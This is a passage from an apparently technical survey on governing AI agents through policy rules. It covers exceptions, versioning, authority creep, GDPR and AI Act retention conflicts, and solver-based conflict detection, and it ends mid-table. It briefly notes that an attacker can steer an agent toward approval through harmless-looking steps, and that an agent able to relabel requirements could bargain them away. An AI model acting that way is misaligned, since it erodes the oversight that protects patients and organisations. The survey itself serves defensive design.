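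### Temporary exceptions

A temporary exception loosens a policy for a fixed period. A person has to approve the exception before it starts, but software can end it without approval because ending it only tightens the rules.

One of Mavračić's policy cards governs an assistant that suggests how urgently patients need care. Its exception for remote clinics lasts 12 hours and requires a record of two people's approval and a callback reference. The card format accepts any whole number of minutes, hours, days or years, so a 50-year expiry time would also be valid. An organisation needs its own limit on how long exceptions can last. It also needs a limit on renewals, since staff could keep a 12-hour exception in force permanently by renewing it twice a day.

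In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) attach the time limit to the delegation instead. In their example, a user, Bob, lets an agent act for him for one hour. The agent can open a folder only if Bob may view it, the delegation is still valid, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation the folder belongs to. After the hour ends, the next check fails without anyone having to edit the folder's permissions.

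### Versions, staged release and rollback

Under Mavračić's scheme, an organisation registers each version of a card before using it. It stores the version number, a checksum that reveals later alterations, and the approved exceptions with their expiry times. Any change creates a new version, and someone has to approve the card again.

Formal review suits rules that stay in force for months. A Progent policy may change after every tool call, so requiring approval each time would defeat its purpose. An organisation could instead formally review the permanent rules and log the policy versions the model writes during each task.

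Investigators also need to know which version of the policy was in force when an agent acted. AgenticRei records every decision with a hash of the loaded policy, which is a short code computed from the policy's text. The record contains the names of the request's attributes but not their values, so investigators cannot reproduce the decision from the record alone. Joshi and colleagues also note that the log is not tamper-evident.

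Before enforcing a new version of its rules, an organisation can test it on artificial requests. Mavračić suggests simulating difficult conditions, such as a burst of fraudulent transactions. The organisation can then run the new version beside the old one and log the new version's decisions without enforcing them, as AWS's service allows. If the results look right, it can enforce the new version for a few agents before extending it to the rest.

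During such a release, the same export might succeed in one department and fail in another. Even when an organisation wants all its engines to switch together, some may receive the new version later than others. Raghav and colleagues leave version consistency across distributed engines to future research. An approval given under the old version may also need to expire, like the stale approvals that ACCA rejects.

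If the new version causes trouble, the organisation may want to restore the old one. Mavračić's cards include a backout plan for this. Under the plan, serious events, such as a payment to a sanctioned party, trigger an immediate review.

However, a rollback can loosen the rules. Suppose version 2 lowered the hospital's export limit from 500 records to 200 but also contains a mistake elsewhere. Returning to version 1 would raise the limit, so it needs approval under the same safeguard. To avoid waiting in an emergency, the hospital could prepare a minimal policy that permits only actions every recent version also permits. Software could switch to this policy immediately, provided it still allows the calls that outstanding duties require.

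After a rollback, the hospital also has to decide whether duties created by the withdrawn version still apply.

### Authority creep

Joshi and colleagues cite an account of authority creep in financial services, where firms introduced agents to support human decisions. Teams then gradually relaxed confirmation requirements and raised the limits on independent action. Eventually the agents had the powers of a high-risk system, but the firms still supervised them as cautious pilot projects. The product team owned the model, engineers owned the infrastructure and compliance staff owned the policy, so no team could reconstruct who had authorised an action.

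Regulation may not require a review either. The model risk guidance that US banking regulators issued in April 2026 excludes agents, although it leaves each bank responsible for governing them.

Requiring approval for every change that loosens a rule helps, but an agent's authority can still grow gradually if approvers compare each version only with the one before it. Ten successive increases of 10% raise a limit of 500 records to almost 1,300, though each step may look minor. TRAP misses gradual declines for the same reason.

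The hospital could therefore compare every proposal with the last fully reviewed version as well. At the tenth increase, the approver would see that the proposed limit was more than two and a half times the reviewed one. The hospital could also require a new full review once the difference passes a set size.

This comparison misses limits set outside the policy, like the cut-off for high-value payments in AgenticRei's example. Rules for automatic approval need the same scrutiny, because each one lets software accept changes that a person used to examine.

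### Letting a lower authority extend the rules

Joshi and colleagues argue that the structural remedy for authority creep is a protocol for delegated updates, which would let a lower authority extend a higher one's rules but not override them. The hospital's cardiology department might add rules for its own study, for example, but it would still need the hospital's authorisation to raise the export limit. Joshi and colleagues say that designing such a protocol is an open problem.

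One difficulty is deciding what counts as an extension under default-deny. Suppose the hospital's policy has no rule on summary statistics, so the engine blocks their export. If the department adds a rule allowing these exports, it fills a gap in the hospital's policy but also reverses a denial.

Progent layers policies by checking the higher authority's policy first and consulting the lower authority's only if no rule in the higher one matches. The department could therefore allow the export of statistics, but not anything the hospital explicitly forbids.

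The procedure can produce a combination that allows more than the higher policy does alone, although Shi and colleagues also state that this never happens. In the example, the hospital's policy alone would block the export of the statistics, but the two policies together allow it. Also, even if the department wants stricter rules for its own patients, it cannot forbid a call that the hospital explicitly allows.

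Ibrahim and Li set a firmer limit on what agents can gain. Their method adds rules for agents to an existing access policy without changing what people may do. An agent gets access only through a chain of delegations that starts with a person who already has it. Each delegation should also be narrower than the one before, but Ibrahim and Li let designers in each field define "narrower". It is unclear, for example, whether permission to edit one patient's record is narrower than permission to read a hundred. Their method governs who may act for whom but does not cover changes to the policy itself.

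For permissions, the hospital could set an outer limit and let the department adopt any rules within it. The subset test could check each proposal. A complete protocol would also have to cover duties and dispensations, and specify what happens to the department's rules when the hospital tightens the limit.

### Learning rules from logs

Software could also draft new rules from records of what agents have done, which *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes as future work. In the paper's current system, an agent reads written rules and reasons about them before each action. One rule takes effect only when a supplier is disrupted and requires a manager to review any substitute. The agent referred the decision to the manager in all ten test runs. This rule existed before the test, and the system did not learn or rewrite it.

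Bandara and colleagues suggest that software could later revise such rules using the accumulated records of the agents' reasoning, but they have not tested the idea. Raghav and colleagues also list policies that adapt to changing conditions as future work.

Learning rules from logs could automate authority creep. Suppose managers at the hospital approve fifty separate exports of slightly more than 500 records. Software might then propose a higher limit, although the managers judged only those fifty cases. The hospital could put rules drafted from logs through the same safeguard as any other change, and show the approver both the current limit and the last one that someone reviewed in full.

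## Where conflicting requirements come from and who may settle them

A hospital can review every change to its own policy and still face contradictory rules, because legislators, funders, suppliers and partner organisations also set requirements that its AI agents have to meet. Some of these conflicts disappear when someone reads the texts closely. The rest need a decision, which often only one particular person or body has the power to make.

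### Laws, contracts, departments and partners

Two laws can cover the same product. Under the EU's original AI Act, an AI safety component in a machine would have had to comply with both that law and the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap. Most of the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to such machines, and the European Commission must add corresponding ones to the machinery rules by August 2028.

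Rules also differ between countries. Jameson's *Mind the gap* compares British and EU guidance for developers of generative AI and finds that the two broadly agree but differ on documentation and on especially sensitive kinds of personal data. A developer can often satisfy both regulators by following the stricter rule, but not if one requires a disclosure that the other forbids.

A contract can conflict with a law. Suppose a supplier's standard terms let it delete an agent's logs after 30 days, but the law requires the hospital using the agent to keep them for six months. The terms don't release the hospital from its legal duty, so it has to change the contract or copy the logs before the supplier deletes them.

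Conflicts inside an organisation often arise because each department writes rules for its own task. The hospital's security team may want to keep detailed logs for a year to investigate break-ins, while its privacy office wants the same logs deleted quickly. Joshi and colleagues describe an organisation that bans all data exports, a project that permits one, and a regulatory exception for subpoenaed data.

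The hospital and the university disagree over whether to delete records after 6 months or keep them for 12. Their dispute is harder to settle than one between two departments of a company, where the board can decide, because neither principal can overrule the other. They have to agree on terms or give up the exchange.

### Keeping logs under the AI Act and erasing data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how much personal data an organisation may collect and how long it may keep them. The AI Act requires certain AI systems to log what they do, and these logs must be kept for at least six months. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, but it needs little personal data. *AI Data Retention Strategy under the GDPR and the EU AI Act*, a guide from the consultancy TechGDPR, presents the two laws as a choice between deleting now and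 documenting for a decade, but the ten-year requirement does not apply to the logs.

An agent that screens the hospital's job applicants is a better test of these rules than the hospital's research agent, because the AI Act treats recruitment as high-risk. The research agent sends datasets, which is not obviously a high-risk use, and the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

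*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to be able to log events that help people identify risks and monitor how it works. *Article 26* (AI Act Service Desk) requires the deployer, here the hospital, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) sets the same minimum for the company that provides the system. Articles 19 and 26 both make an exception where other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data".

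None of these logging duties applies yet. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues gave August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk systems, which was correct at the time. The European Union has since moved that date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists duties that the delay doesn't affect, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot.

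Suppose the hospital starts using a newly released screening agent in January 2028. The agent assesses an application on 10 January. The hospital rejects the applicant, and on 10 March she asks the hospital to erase all her data. The GDPR's *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* requires the hospital to erase the data without undue delay if, for example, it no longer needs them. But the AI Act requires it to keep the log until at least 10 July.

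The hospital can resolve most of this conflict by separating the log from the application. Article 12 doesn't require the log to contain a CV, and it prescribes specific contents, such as the input data behind a match, only for remote biometric identification. The hospital can log an application number, the time, the criteria, the agent's score and the reviewer's decision. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, recommends similar measures for another purpose in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), including replacing people's identities with codes where feasible. In March, the hospital erases the CV and keeps the log entry.

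The entry is still personal data as long as the hospital can link the number to the applicant. But one exception to the right to erasure covers data that an organisation needs to comply with a legal obligation, according to *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The hospital can rely on this exception once the AI Act's duty applies. Until then, it needs another reason to keep the entry, such as defending itself against a discrimination claim.

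The exception covers only what the duty makes necessary. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) apply this approach to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under the guidelines, the duty to protect minors can justify processing personal data if the platform can demonstrate that the processing is necessary and proportionate, but the duty alone doesn't justify storing a user's age permanently.

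After 10 July, the AI Act sets the minimum time the hospital must keep the entry, and the GDPR sets the maximum by requiring the hospital to delete the entry once it no longer needs it. Keeping the entry for eight months satisfies both laws if the hospital can justify the last two months.

#### A circular exception

The exceptions become circular when translated literally into code. Under the AI Act, the hospital keeps the log unless data protection law provides otherwise. Under the GDPR, it erases the data unless another law requires it to keep them. Each rule depends on the outcome of the other, and both "keep" and "erase" are consistent answers. The Rego engine would reject this pair of rules because it bans rules that refer to themselves, even indirectly.

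A lawyer would probably resolve this circularity by noting that the right to erasure already has an exception for legal obligations, so it doesn't "provide otherwise". The AI Act's exception would then apply to more specific rules, such as a national law that sets a shorter limit for recruitment data. This reading makes sense of both texts, because the six-month minimum would mean very little for logs about people if every erasure request could override it.

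Ranking the laws doesn't settle the question as easily. According to an EDPB consultation report (2026), respondents welcomed the board's confirmation that the Digital Services Act and the GDPR have equal rank and that organisations must interpret them compatibly. The AI Act is also an EU regulation, but one of its clauses leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from a few stated exceptions. If a real contradiction remained after careful reading, that clause would favour the GDPR.

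The hospital still has to decide how much detail its monitoring needs, and agents make this harder because their logs often include whole documents and conversations. Deleting the link between application numbers and names protects applicants, but it may also prevent the hospital from investigating a complaint that the agent treated one of them unfairly. Once a responsible person has made this decision, software can apply it to thousands of log entries.

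The legal position may also change. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, notes that a separate proposal affecting the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in October. In June, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *A view from Brussels* that the Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. A hospital that codes its retention rules now should record each rule's start date and the legal interpretation behind it, so that it can find and revise the rules later.

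### Requirements that nobody may waive, that an authority may waive, and that the parties may trade

Software needs information about who may change each requirement before it tries to settle a conflict. This authority varies, as the AI Act's rules for police who use AI to identify people from recordings show. The police may never use such a system in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. To search for a particular suspect, they generally need authorisation from a judge or another authority whose decision a court can review. They are free to organise the staff and resources for human oversight themselves.

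| Who may change the requirement | Example at the hospital | What software may do |
|---|---|---|
| None of the parties | A patient's legal right to erasure, where it applies | Reject any terms that violate it |
| A named authority | Exports need the privacy officer's approval | Ask that authority and follow its decision |
| The parties themselves | The delivery date and file format of a dataset | Bargain within limits that each party has approved |

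The parties can negotiate only the requirements in the last row, because only those are theirs to give up. If the hospital's and the university's agents agreed to ignore a patient's right to erasure, they would be trading away a right that belongs to the patient, even if both organisations were satisfied. The agents also cannot approve an export on the privacy officer's behalf, but they can ask the officer and make the rest of their agreement depend on the answer.

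The wording of a rule often doesn't show which row it belongs in. The hospital's 6-month limit could be an internal precaution that the privacy officer may extend, or a promise in the consent form that patients signed, in which case the hospital would have to ask them to agree to a longer period. The university's 12-month minimum might come from a research funder that grants exceptions or from a law that allows none. In code, each rule is just a number of months, so a program that searches for acceptable terms might settle on nine months in all of these cases, even where nobody present has the right to agree to it.

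Every requirement therefore needs a label that records its source and who may change it. Sometimes the label has to apply to only part of a rule. The six-month minimum for keeping the recruitment logs is fixed, for example, but the hospital and its supplier can negotiate how much longer to keep them. If the privacy officer decides that nine months is the longest period the hospital can justify, the negotiable range is six to nine months.

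For requirements that an authority may waive, the label must also state when approval is needed. The hospital's privacy officer must approve an export before it happens, because nobody can reliably undo it. The police may request authorisation up to 48 hours after they start using the system. If the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that use. They must also document every use in the police file, so the software has to delete the data but keep a record that the search took place.

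Sometimes a legislator or regulator has the authority to settle a conflict. The Digital Omnibus allows some AI Act requirements for products to be limited where other EU law protects people at least as well, and the Commission must specify these cases by August 2027. Neither a manufacturer nor its AI agent can decide that a product qualifies.

These labels differ from limits on what an agent may do by itself. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sorts the actions of a hospital discharge system into three tiers. Its agents may read a patient's chart without review and may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but they may never sign a discharge order. A clinician may sign one, so "prohibited" here means that only a person may make the decision. If the label were only "prohibited", the software would have no basis for choosing between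 refusing the request for good and passing it to someone.

If a requirement has no label, the safe default is to treat it as one that the parties cannot waive. This will block some harmless agreements until someone classifies the requirement. The agents must not assign the labels themselves, because an agent that could mark a requirement as negotiable could bargain it away.

### What official bodies say about agents

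Official guidance on agents mostly consists of recommendations, and some of the relevant standards do not exist yet.

Singapore's government published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance and to keep people meaningfully accountable for what it does. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain responsible under existing law.

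Joshi and colleagues point out that SR 26-2, the model risk guidance from the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators, excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote. It leaves each bank to govern such systems itself, so a bank cannot use it as a rulebook for its agents. Other laws, such as the requirement to report large cash transactions, still apply to those agents.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint advisory with the US agencies CISA and the NSA and other allies addresses agents directly. It recommends checking permissions afresh for each call and keeping a lasting record of what an agent did and under whose authority. An organisation can make these recommendations binding on itself by adopting them in its policy or in a contract.

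The US standards institute NIST has started an initiative on standards for agents, but Joshi and colleagues describe those standards as still being written. NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk organises that work but doesn't specify how software should enforce a decision. Joshi and colleagues find the same gap in AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. One of its controls requires organisations to prevent unauthorised actions but lets them choose how.

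The AI Act is binding, but its duties depend mainly on what a system is for. The Digital Omnibus includes agentic AI in a list that helps define which systems an assessment body is qualified to inspect, but this creates no separate duties for agents. Jameson reports that Britain's Information Commission opened a call for evidence on agentic AI in October, so its position is still developing.

### Accountability for an automated settlement

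An organisation is still responsible when it lets software settle a conflict. If the hospital keeps an applicant's data for eight months, it has to show that it needed them, whether a clerk or a program chose the period.

Inside the hospital, who is responsible depends on the kind of requirement. The privacy officer answers for any exception she grants. When two agents bargain over a delivery date, nobody reviews the individual agreement, so the manager who approved their bargaining range is responsible for it. Someone also has to be responsible for how requirements are labeled, because a legal duty wrongly marked as negotiable could affect every later agreement.

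The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove they have done so. Naming a department is too vague; better evidence names the reviewer and states what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where a case goes next.

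Arora and colleagues apply this to conflicts between agents in the discharge system. One agent reconciles a patient's medication, and another deals with insurers and appointments. If their results conflict, a coordinating agent must refer the matter to a clinician. If a time limit passes, it hands the case to the clinician on call. Arora and colleagues have not tested the design, and they cite research showing that human oversight is often only nominal. Kaptein and colleagues add that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval stage through a series of harmless-looking steps. The clinician therefore needs to see how the conflict arose as well as the proposed solution.

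Besides the policy version, AgenticRei's log records the rule that matched a request and who issued the agent's credentials. This is a good start for an ordinary decision, but an investigator who wants to understand a settlement also needs the rule that lost. A fuller record would contain:

- Both requirements, with their versions, sources and labels
- The facts that the software relied on, and where it obtained them
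- The method that settled the conflict, and any exception or approved range it used
- The outcome, including new duties and their deadlines
- The person responsible, and how someone affected can challenge the result

When two organisations settle a conflict, each should keep a copy of the same agreed terms, so that neither can later produce a different version. The record alone doesn't show that the agreement is legally binding, because that depends on whether an agent can commit its principal.

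The record must also comply with the GDPR. AgenticRei's log reveals little about anyone because it omits the values of a request's attributes. For the research agent's export, however, the hospital could safely store many of these values, because the engine compares the dataset's class and number, the recipient and the approval's status, none of which requires a patient's name or diagnosis.

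## Detecting conflicts between rules

A label can show who may change a requirement, but not which other requirements conflict with it. The hospital may have hundreds of rules, written by different people over several years, and a reviewer who reads them one at a time will probably miss some contradictions. Once the rules are in code, software can compare them before an agent starts work.

### Kinds of conflict

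Researchers worked out the main kinds of conflict in the 1990s, when organisations began to automate the management of large computer networks. Moffett and Sloman (1994), in *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, start from overlap: two policies can conflict only if they have some person, program or object in common. Four kinds of conflict matter most for the hospital's agents:

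| Conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| A permission and a prohibition cover the same action | The study permits an export that the hospital forbids |
| An obligation requires a forbidden action | The agent must delete old records, but a court order forbids deleting evidence |
| Two obligations cannot both be met | The hospital requires deletion within 6 months, and the university requires storage for at least 12 |
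| Several rules draw on one limited resource | Two studies each require £300 of computing from a budget of £400 |

Software can detect the conflicts in the top two rows without knowing what the action means, by finding two rules of opposite kinds with the same agent, action and target. Detecting the conflicts in the other two rows requires some knowledge of time or money. In an example from Moffett and Sloman, one manager must take a computer out of service for maintenance while another must keep it running for scheduled work.

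The kinds of conflict also differ in how much trouble they cause. When one rule permits an action and another prohibits it, the engine needs a precedence rule to decide. When an agent is required to do something forbidden, the enforcement point blocks the action, but the work may stop. Moffett and Sloman see no conflict when someone is permitted to do something but instructed not to. They still advise managers to look for such cases, since the permission may be unnecessary.

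Two permissions can also conflict if an organisation doesn't want the same person or agent to hold both. Lupu and Sloman (1997), in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, mention a manager who may both approve payments and sign the cheques. Similarly, an agent that can request an export should not be able to record the approval for it. The permissions in each pair don't contradict each other, so somebody has to tell the software which pairs of actions are incompatible.

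Lupu and Sloman also built a tool that searches for conflicts. They consider preventing all overlaps neither possible nor desirable, because many are harmless and precedence rules already settle others. Their tool therefore leaves out overlaps that a precedence rule covers, so people have fewer cases to examine.

### Checking the export rules with a solver

To search for a conflict, software writes each rule as a formula that is true for exactly the requests the rule covers. For a request *r*, the hospital's ban and the study's permission become:

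*H*(*r*) = export ∧ patient records ∧ ¬approved

*S*(*r*) = research agent ∧ export ∧ heart study ∧ partner university

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each term is a condition on the request, so "approved" is true if the privacy officer has approved the export of this dataset. The rules conflict if at least one request makes both formulas true:

∃*r*: *H*(*r*) ∧ *S*(*r*).

The software passes this question to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. It can handle numbers, text and sets as well as yes-or-no conditions. Here the combined formula contains six different conditions, none of which rules out another. The solver therefore returns an example request, in which the research agent asks to export patient records from the heart study to the partner university without approval. A person can then judge whether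 this request matters.

Ordinary tests might miss the conflict, for instance if every test request included an approval. The solver covers every request that the formulas can describe, so if it proves that no request satisfies both, the two rules cannot conflict.

Adding "approved" to the study's permission would remove the conflict, because the combined formula would then contain both "approved" and "not approved", which no request can satisfy. The solver can confirm that this change works, but someone with authority over the study has to agree to it.

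### Checking the retention duties

For two duties, the test is reversed. A permission and a prohibition conflict if some request satisfies both formulas, whereas two duties conflict if nothing the agent could do satisfies both. Let *t* be the number of months between the export and the deletion of the records. The hospital requires *t* ≤ 6 and the university requires *t* ≥ 12, so together they require

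12 ≤ *t* ≤ 6.

No number meets this condition, because 12 is greater than 6. The solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves that no date works, not just that the search found none.

Limits like these are easy to check for any number of parties. The duties conflict if the longest minimum is greater than the shortest maximum. The software can also compare the periods two at a time, because if every pair overlaps, at least one date suits everyone.

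Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict over a shared budget. If three studies each require at least £150 of computing and the budget is £400, any two of them fit, but all three need £450. The software has to test the three duties and the budget together.

### Belnap logic: conflict and no answer as results

A denial from Cedar looks the same whether or not some permission also covered the request. Bruns and Huth, in *Access Control via Belnap Logic* (2011), keep this information by using a logic with four values: grant, deny, conflict and gap. A gap means that no rule gave an answer. In their language, PBel, a basic rule grants or denies if its condition holds and otherwise returns a gap. One way to combine two rules is to collect everything they return. For the hospital's ban and the study's permission, this gives:

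| Request | Ban | Permission | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export study records to the university, not approved | Deny | Grant | Conflict |
| Export study records to the university, approved | Gap | Grant | Grant |
| Export study records to a drug company, not approved | Deny | Gap | Deny |
| Read a study record | Gap | Gap | Gap |

Let *G* be the condition under which at least one rule grants a request, and *D* the condition under which at least one denies it. The combined policy has no conflicts if ¬(*G* ∧ *D*) holds for every request, and no gaps if *G* ∨ *D* holds for every request. For these two rules, the conflict test is the solver check above. The same method works when *G* and *D* come from whole policies written by several departments.

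The hospital should look for conflicts before it converts conflicts and gaps into a yes or no, for example by denying the request in both cases. Bruns and Huth illustrate this with a firewall whose rules form an ordered list. The first matching rule wins, so the list can never return a conflict. When they ignore the order and collect the results of all matching rules, two rules conflict over incoming traffic from trusted addresses. The order may be a deliberate way to resolve that conflict, or it may be hiding a mistake.

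A solver can also report conflicts that cannot occur. In another of their examples, a policy grants reading and denies writing, and the analysis finds a conflict for a request that does both. If no request does both, the policy's author can add that as an assumption, and the warning disappears. But a wrong assumption hides real conflicts. This one could become wrong if an agent later gets a tool that opens a file for editing, because a single call may then both read and write.

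Bruns and Huth prove that their analysis is coNP-complete. One example request is enough to show that a conflict exists, but no known method can quickly rule out conflicts for every set of policies. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions allow about a million combinations, though solvers usually avoid trying them all.

AgenticRei has no check of this kind. Joshi and colleagues regard Belnap logic as a complement to their system, used to analyze the rules before deployment, while AgenticRei applies them at runtime.

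### What Cedar's tools can prove

In 2025, Amazon Web Services released a free toolkit for analysing Cedar policies. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the toolkit can compare two sets of policies and report whether they are equivalent, whether the new set allows more or less than the old one, or whether each allows something the other doesn't. Within a single set, it looks for permissions that have no effect, conditions that can never be met, and kinds of action that the policies always deny.

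In AWS's example, a photo-sharing app lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits this policy into three simpler ones, including a prohibition on viewing private photos. The toolkit reports that the new version allows less, because the prohibition also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. The developer removes the prohibition and limits the image permission to public images, and the toolkit then proves the two versions equivalent.

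The toolkit's standard checks would not flag the hospital's conflict. They report that a prohibition overrides a permission only if it blocks everything the permission allows, and the study's permission still works once the privacy officer has approved. SymCert, a framework for building Cedar analyses (Torlak, 2026), has a more suitable test, which checks whether two policy sets are disjoint, meaning that no request is allowed by both. A developer could rewrite the hospital's ban as a permission for the requests it blocks and compare that with the study's permission. The test would return the unapproved export as a counterexample.

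Torlak used the proof checker Lean to prove that this test and four others are sound and complete. Soundness means that if the analysis finds no counterexample, none exists. Completeness means every counterexample it reports is a possible request. The proofs assume that the solver works correctly and that requests match the developer's description of the data. They also cover only what Cedar can express, so the tests can't compare the two retention duties.

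Torlak reports that Zelkova, a related tool that does this kind of analysis for the language that controls access to Amazon's cloud, already handles about a billion queries a day. It is sound but not complete, so some of its warnings may be false.

### Comparing a request with an offer in ODRL

When two organisations exchange data, they have to compare duties as well as permissions. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, can express both. Developers of data spaces, in which organisations share datasets under stated terms, have adopted it, but in August 2025 its official formal semantics was still a draft in ordinary prose, so two programs could interpret the same policy differently. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti et al., 2025) proposes a precise formal semantics.

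They represent what has happened as a table of events, each with a time, an actor, an action and an asset. A history satisfies a policy if it meets three conditions:

- Every event matches at least one permission.
- No event matches a prohibition.
- Every obligation has an event that fulfils it.

Suppose the university requests data under a policy *p*, and the hospital offers it under a policy *p′*. The request is acceptable if every history that satisfies *p* also satisfies *p′*, written

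*p* ⊑ *p′*.

Progent's subset test works similarly, but it compares only the calls that two policies allow. Comparing histories also reveals differences in duties.

For policies that contain only plain permissions, prohibitions and obligations, Salas and colleagues prove that two checks are enough. The hospital must permit everything that the university's policy permits, and for each of the hospital's obligations, the university must have accepted one that is at least as strict. If either check fails, the policies conflict. (Both policies must first be free of internal contradictions.)

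This definition is broader than the solver's test for duties. If the hospital requires deletion within 6 months and the parties agree on everything else, the two methods give these results:

| The university's promise | Can both duties be met? | ODRL comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 3 months | Yes | No conflict |
| Delete within 9 months | Yes, for example in month 5 | Conflict |
| Delete in month 12 or later | No | Conflict |

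In the middle row, the university could satisfy both policies but has not promised to. It can resolve the conflict by promising a shorter period, without breaking any rule of its own. In the last row, at least one party would have to change its requirement. Software that reports only "conflict" does not distinguish the two cases, so the hospital would benefit from running both tests.

Salas and colleagues also define a stricter comparison, in which any difference in meaning counts as a conflict. Under it, even the promise to delete within 3 months conflicts with the hospital's policy. This comparison suits parties unwilling to change any of their terms.

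The method first removes the parts of each policy that the policy's own prohibitions rule out, which Salas and colleagues describe as redundant. Removing a permission that a prohibition already cancels is harmless. But if a prohibition covers every way of fulfilling a duty, no history can satisfy the policy, and deleting the duty would make the policy look satisfiable. Software should therefore check each policy for internal contradictions before comparing it with another.

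The UPCAST project uses the researchers' software to support negotiation in data marketplaces. The proof does not cover some other ODRL features, such as duties that someone must fulfil before using a permission. Salas and colleagues translate policies into database queries in first-order logic. No algorithm can always decide whether one unrestricted query of this kind contains another, but ODRL policies use a more limited form, for which the problem may be easier. Salas and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of their semantics to future work, so its complexity is not yet known.

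### Speed and detection rates

Torlak tested a demonstration tool on eight sample applications published by Cedar's developers, each with 2 to 15 policies. The tool took at most 7 seconds per application, and the median query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. It found possible mistakes in three applications, all of them policies that were redundant or that other policies made ineffective.

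These results show that the analysis is fast on small policy sets, but they do not give a detection rate, because nobody had first established how many problems the applications contained. Salas and colleagues report no experiments, and Bruns and Huth work through examples. There seems to be no measured detection rate for any realistic set of policies, for either agents or conventional software.

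For Cedar, the proofs partly make up for this, since a sound and complete test finds every overlap of the kind it looks for. But they do not show how many of an organisation's real conflicts appear in its formulas. NOMOS, for example, produced no rules for several sections of the policies it translated, and a solver cannot find a conflict with a rule that was never translated. To measure the whole process, researchers could ask experts to list the conflicts in an organisation's written policies and then count how many the software finds.

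### What checks before deployment miss

Some conflicts depend on facts that arise only while the agent is running. Suppose the hospital forbids deleting any dataset on a list of legal evidence. If the list is empty when the software checks the rules, it finds no conflict between this ban and the duty to delete old records. A month later, a court order adds the heart study to the list, and the agent is now both required to delete the study and forbidden to do so. The hospital could use the solver to check whether any possible list would cause a conflict, but that would produce many warnings about situations that never occur. It is more practical to repeat the check whenever the list changes and before each deletion.

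Rules can also block each other over a sequence of actions. Suppose the hospital's agent may send a dataset only after the university's agent has signed an agreement, and the university's agent may sign only after receiving the dataset. Neither agent can act first, but no single request triggers both rules because they cover different actions by different agents.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) deals with sequences by checking a plan before the agent starts. A language model writes the plan as a set of steps and branches, and a program verifier checks whether any route through it could break a rule or get stuck. One rule, for example, lets an airline agent cancel a reservation only after confirming that the customer has not yet taken any of the flights. Because the agent may depart from its plan, a monitor also checks each call at runtime. In tests on 207 tasks, the agents never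 broke the formal rules, and on average they completed 1.7 times as many tasks as under the best competing method.

Under the hospital's and university's rules, no plan that completes the exchange could pass SOTERIA's check. But a failed check does not prove that the rules conflict, because the model may have written a bad plan. After a fixed number of attempts, SOTERIA continues with the best partly verified plan. It also checks one task at a time, so it would not discover the problem until someone requested the exchange.

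Any of these tools can miss a conflict when rules use different names for the same thing. If the hospital's rules refer to "patient records" and the university's to "participant data", the solver treats the two terms as unrelated unless someone adds a statement connecting them. Class hierarchies like those in AgenticRei can store such statements, but a person who knows both vocabularies has to confirm that they are right. Moffett and Sloman describe a similar problem inside one organisation, where a scheduling program and a maintenance program keep separate records of the same computer. They conclude that the system cannot detect the resulting conflicts and that its designers have to avoid the duplication.

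Differences in meaning can also produce false conflicts. The retention check counted both parties' periods from the date of export. If the university instead counts its 12 months from the date it enrolled the patients, 8 months before the export, its rule requires only *t* ≥ 4, and deletion in month 5 would satisfy both parties. There is also no conflict if the university only needs to keep an anonymized version, because the hospital's limit applies only to identifiable records.

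All of these checks also require both sets of rules in one place. The university may refuse to share its security rules because they could help an attacker, or its minimum terms because they would weaken its bargaining position. The hospital can still propose a specific retention period and see whether the university accepts it. If the university refuses 6 months without giving a reason, the hospital learns that this period is unacceptable, but not which rule it conflicts with or whether another period would work.

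## Settling conflicts by fixed precedence

When the research agent asks to export heart study records without approval, the hospital's ban and the study's permission both apply, but the policy engine has to return one answer. Deployed engines settle every conflict of this kind with a precedence rule fixed in advance. This takes almost no time, and the same request always gets the same answer, but that answer depends on which rule was chosen.

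### Four strategies for one request

In its May draft specification for the Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft defines four strategies. Suppose the hospital's ban has priority 100 and applies to everyone, and the study's permission has priority 50 and applies to one agent:

| Strategy | Rule that wins | Closest XACML algorithm | Unapproved export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Any rule that denies | Deny-overrides | Denied |
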